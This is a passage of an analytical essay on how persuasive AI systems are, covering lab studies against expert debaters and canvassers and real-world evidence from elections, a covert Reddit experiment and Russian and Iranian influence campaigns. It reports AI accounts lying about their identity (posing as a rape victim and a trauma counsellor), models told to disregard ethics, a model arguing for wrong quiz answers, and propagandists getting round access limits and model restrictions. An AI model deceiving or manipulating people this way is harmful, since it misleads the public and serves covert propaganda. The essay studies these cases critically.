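The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth. The 19 canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

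After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

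The AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters is based on its average across three studies. Compared with only the AI conversations from the same study, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards, so coaching seems to have narrowed the gap. The AI was ahead on all ten policies, and its lead was larger with listeners who were initially more opposed.

Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 of the listeners rated the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

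### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues included an AI that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. It did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

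The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, although they found it more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

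These correlations don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. But the result with the slowed AI is direct evidence that its lead over experts came from writing faster. If the AI had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, or found much better arguments, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote at their speed. Its arguments may still be slightly better or worse than theirs, since the interval allows for a difference of more than a point in either direction.

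Throughput depends partly on ability, because a fast typist who knew nothing about housing policy could not make 37 relevant claims about it in 15 minutes. Even at human speed, the AI matched champion debaters who had spent weeks preparing. The slowed AI was still instructed to provide lots of information, and might do better with instructions designed for short messages. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't save time by sending paragraphs they had prepared in advance.

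### Small differences between human persuaders

The human persuaders within each group were similarly effective. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of their individual effects was only about 0.7 points. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 points in the same two studies.

If the debaters' talent follows a bell curve, the best of a million similar debaters would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. At 0.7 points per standard deviation, that adds 3.4 points to the average debater's 8.3, for a total of 11.7, which is still below the AI's result. AI Futures Project is probably right that a large city has better persuaders than a village, but their extra skill wouldn't have made much difference in these conversations.

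The AI moved listeners several points further than the debaters did, so the small spread does not show that listeners were close to the limit of how far anyone could move them. The debaters seem to have reached a limit on how much they could say in the time available, and the AI did not have that limit.

A short text conversation with a stranger also leaves out much of what makes some people more persuasive than others. A gifted politician may depend on voice, reputation and years of contact with the same supporters. The experiment is therefore better evidence about online canvassing than about the charismatic leaders who appear in arguments about superintelligence.

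### Signatures, donations and wrong answers

Changing someone's opinion may take different skills from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models ask them to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

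In the first study, the researchers tried 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that changed opinions most did not tend to gain the most signatures (correlation 0.05). With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that changing opinions and gaining signatures are unrelated.

In the second study, arguing from facts about the issue was the most effective of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for gaining signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for instructions that let the model combine strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. If skill at changing opinions doesn't reliably help with getting signatures, skill at engineering is unlikely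 to help much with both.

In the last study of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

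This result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The human persuaders were well trained, the AI had about three times their effect, and donors did give up money. But participants could lose at most £1, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus, so they would be unlikely to accept this one.

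Losing money on a quiz is closer to a real sacrifice of self-interest, since only the persuader benefits. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. They also paid human persuaders for getting a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

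People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. This fell to 62 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, counting arguments for both right and wrong answers. That lead shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had confidently rejected such an argument became less willing to follow Claude afterwards. Human persuaders had no similar decline in influence.

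The quiz takers suffered a real loss, but they didn't knowingly act against their interest, because Claude had convinced them that the wrong answer was right. Claude's human rivals were also online workers with no special training. The donation study involved experts, but hardly any loss. Neither study is a good test of whether an AI could persuade someone to knowingly make a large sacrifice. The quiz takers are more like a plant manager who connects a dangerous system to the internet believing it is safe.

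### Isolating carry-over

General-purpose models reached expert level in these conversations, but they had learned from text full of speeches, sales pitches and arguments, so their success may come from that text rather than from technical skill carrying over to persuasion. The results are better evidence that the same general method can produce both skills, since developers used text prediction and post-training to build models that can write software and persuade people.

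The contest between two copies of the same model, one trained on mathematics and the other on translation, would isolate carry-over. A third copy could also test for a shared method.

| Copy | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Technical | Mathematics and code, with a program checking the answers |
| Comparison | Translation of technical documents |
| Social | Conversations with people, scored by how far the listener's opinion moved |

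All three copies would then receive the same short conversational training, as many of the models in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* did. Without it, the technical copy might be less persuasive only because its technical training had made it worse at conversation. The copies would have the same instructions, and a computer would randomly assign listeners to them. If the technical copy then persuaded people more than the comparison copy did, the difference would be carry-over. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would also show whether the gains in persuasion level off as ability increases.

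Each copy should talk to some listeners at full speed and to others at human speed. If the technical copy were more persuasive only at full speed, practice on mathematics and code might just have taught it to write longer answers with more facts. A lead at human speed would suggest it had learned to choose better arguments or judge its listeners better.

With ratings before and after each conversation, about two thousand conversations per copy at each speed would probably be enough to detect a two-point difference, compared with ten thousand for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because most of the gain on new games disappeared when He and colleagues reran their training on party games.

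To test a system that starts with only engineering skills, researchers would have to remove persuasion from the text it first learns from. This would be very hard because even a lathe manual includes text meant to persuade readers to wear goggles.

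## AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid and had agreed to a conversation, whereas a voter who gets a text message from a campaign can delete it unread. If AI systems were as persuasive outside the experiments as in them, there should be some sign of it by now in elections, on social media or in government propaganda.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion outside the laboratory and found hardly any. He accepts that models are now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, as Clark reports from 18,978 of them. But he thinks the lack of a matching effect elsewhere also bears on how far AI progress will extend from checkable tasks, where it has been fastest, to "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to score. Nobody knows the answer, and most fuzzy tasks provide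 little evidence either way. Tadepalli considers persuasion a rare exception because we can compare the experiments with what happens in the world.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, they would have caused a late swing that polls partly missed, so Republicans would have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

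This is weak evidence about AI's skill at persuasion. An AI-generated advertisement may be an ordinary one that cost less to make, and it can't answer a viewer's objections. The polls would already have counted anyone the advertisements won over before the pollster called. If the advertisements gained Republicans a point in the last few days, a five-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it.

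A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is much closer to the experiments. One of them reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than a typical conversation in the experiments. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

Suppose each conversation moved the voter by ten points on a 100-point scale, roughly what the large British experiment found. Then

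average effect = share who reply × effect on those who reply = 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

A chatbot that moved its listeners twice as much would raise the average to 0.34 points, but so would an opening message that got twice as many replies. A slight advantage in persuasive skill can decide a contest only when many people listen, and very few did here.

### Attention and trust

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

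He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The gain is useful but modest because, although the model writes messages for almost nothing, the campaign still has to pay to show them to voters.

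Distrust could be a further obstacle. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments tend to treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas a voter may wonder who is paying for the chatbot. But knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't always make people more resistant. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded.

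In pilot studies, many people saw little point in arguing with an AI. They described it as having no real opinions, or as having a fixed position that no argument could change. This belief could make an AI more persuasive in the laboratory but less influential at home, where people can close the chat window. The topics were also ones that few people feel strongly about.

### Forethought's estimate

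In October 2026, the research organisation Forethought published an overall estimate, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). It defines persuasion very broadly, as shifting people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what one wants. This includes deception, building relationships and inventing ideologies as well as winning an argument.

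Linch distinguishes four tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion), and systems meaningfully better than any of these. His best guess is that AI falls between the median human and the median professional.

Experiments suggest that AI's persuasive skill should be placed higher. Besides the contests with canvassers and debaters, Linch cites a 2024 study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the effect was still present two months later. AI may also be more persuasive than the experiments show, because published studies lag behind the newest models and researchers may not have found the best ways to use the models they test. But Linch sees much less AI persuasion in the world than he would expect if AI persuaded at a professional level.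 He gives this impression more weight than the experiments, though he is moderately uncertain.

Linch's estimate is compatible with the laboratory results, because a professional's job includes much more than the conversation. A salesperson has to find customers, get a meeting, and keep a good reputation until the customer needs a replacement. A system could be the best in the world at a 15-minute text conversation but mediocre at the whole job. However, Linch's impression of how much influence AI has had also depends on how many people have tried to use it for persuasion. If few have, he may be underestimating what the models could do.

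### A covert test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 AI-written comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

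For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. A language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

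Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the same forum. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the two figures are about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

The higher figure doesn't measure skill at arguing alone, because the accounts also lied about who they were. According to Linch, they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to some identity in 43 percent of the comments. Claims of personal experience are hard to dispute, and honest users can make only true ones. The accounts also posted the best of 16 drafts, an advantage few users have. A fairer comparison would let people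 invent identities and choose among 16 drafts too.

The forum also made it easier for the AI to get attention, because everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments and the AI's reply had to compete only with other users' replies. So the test is better evidence than a paid experiment that AI can persuade people who have other things to read, but it provides little evidence about people who never asked for an argument.

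Safeguards made little difference, since the researchers told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications. The researchers did not ask the posters for consent, and the forum bans undisclosed bots. They contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

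The affair also made the results hard to check. Asimov's Addendum's *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (2025) reports that the preliminary summary disappeared from the internet and that the university said it would not publish the findings. The released comments aren't labeled with the model or method that produced them, so nobody can use them to compare the three kinds of reply. Users also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were human. Even a delta from a real person shows only what that person was willing to say in public soon after reading the reply, not whether the change lasted.

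### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. The Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have produced much of the center's published material.

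The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa describes, an official of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, which suggests that the story had spread widely enough to worry officials but doesn't show how many people believed it. The recording appeared during anti-government protests, when many people would have been ready to believe bad news about the government.

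The campaign's most surprising success depended even less on AI. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles hate because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a far-right member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who profess support for him. The schools cooperated because they thought the request came from their own authorities, and the story spread because of an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

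The Iranian campaign comes close to a comparison in which only the AI's reach varies. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists and to write social media comments. Outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one had almost two million Facebook followers. The comments typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the campaign's own accounts, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

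Editors' trust was a large part of the difference. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes how one article reached a small newspaper through an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. Because of that relationship, the publisher didn't check the writer's identity. Skill still mattered. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told reporters that AI helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago.

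Tadepalli also uses influence campaigns as evidence, but he relies on OpenAI's first report, which found very little impact. OpenAI rates campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale, where level one means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading further. Its later ratings weaken his case. CyberScoop reports the ratings for two campaigns that used fake accounts, which OpenAI linked to China in June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations reports the rating for an institute that promoted pro-Russian views and falsely listed UNICEF as a partner.

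| Campaign | Main way of reaching people | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns in OpenAI's first report | Their own posts, some with replies by ChatGPT | 2 or lower |
| Two China-linked campaigns | Fake accounts | 1 and 2 |
| Pro-Russian institute | The names of respected organisations | Low 3 |
| Iranian journalists | Articles in existing outlets | 4 |
| Russian research centre | Unwitting staff, fake leaks and impersonation | 5 |

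The ratings rise as campaigns make more use of other people's audiences and reputations. They measure how far a campaign spread, so a high rating doesn't mean it changed many minds. The operators' claims about their influence are also unreliable. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and the Iranians used a misleading calculation to exaggerate their reach on social media.

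### Why effects might be missing or hidden

People may not yet be using AI much for persuasion. Most of the midterm money went to advertisements, and only a few campaigns tried chatbots. The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. If slow uptake is the main reason the effects have been small, they should grow as campaigns learn what works. One of the first things campaigns could try to improve is the low reply rate to text messages.

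Safeguards are another possible reason for the missing evidence. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and they close accounts they catch misusing them. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, although the operators disguised their location to get around this. Refusals are probably only a small part of the explanation, because anyone can download an open model and remove its restrictions. The British experiments showed that extra training can make even a small open model persuasive, so a propagandist who wanted a persuasive chatbot in 2026 could have had one.

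AI persuasion may also be common without anyone having noticed. The known campaigns are the ones investigators caught, and these may be clumsier than the rest. Linvill thinks the Russians were caught partly because they used ChatGPT to save effort. The Zurich accounts posted for four months before the researchers told the moderators about them.

Automated text is common online. Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* reports that the social network X removed about 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer called this "a tiny drop in the ocean". But X's head of product said that most of these accounts were posting about AI to attract offers of paid promotion, so a large number of bots doesn't imply a large effort to change opinions. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that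 they changed anyone's mind, but this is also an impression, since nobody surveyed their readers.

Hidden persuasion could shift public opinion slightly without anyone noticing. If chatbots talked with one voter in a hundred and moved each by ten points, the average would change by a tenth of a point, far too little for a poll to detect. A ten-point shift across a whole country would be very hard to miss, even if nobody knew the cause. So undetected use probably can't explain why we don't see enormous effects.

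### The contrast with mathematics and software

AI's effects on mathematics are easy to see. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems at once, after an average of three hours of computing on each question. In software, too, a working program can be in use the day it is written. If the same models were comparably successful at persuading people, one would expect at least a few famous cases by now. The lack of such cases is some reason to doubt that technical skill brings equal influence over people.

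But success means something different in the two records. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and failed attempts use up only computing time. Anyone who can follow the proof, or run a program that checks it, can confirm the result without trusting the machine that found it. A campaign needs thousands of willing listeners. Developers have also trained models intensively on mathematics and code, but train them to refuse some kinds of manipulation. Any difference between the two records could come from the training, the safeguards or the audience.

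The record of AI persuasion outside the laboratory would look much the same even if technical skill carried over very strongly. Suppose training on mathematics and code had doubled a model's effect on willing listeners from five points to ten. With a reply rate of 1.7 percent, its average effect on all the targeted voters would have risen from 0.085 to 0.17 points. If about two thousand people per group are enough to detect a two-point difference, detecting this 0.085-point difference would take more than a million per group. No campaign has run such a comparison.

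This also weakens Tadepalli's larger inference about fuzzy tasks. Changing a stranger's mind in conversation is a fuzzy task, and models do it well in experiments. In the midterms, the step that failed was getting voters to reply, which is not a fuzzy task because a campaign can easily count replies. Tadepalli could fairly answer that a good persuader knows how to get a reply. But a campaign could test a thousand opening messages in an afternoon and keep the ones that people answer, so this part of persuasion may be easier for a machine to learn than the conversation.
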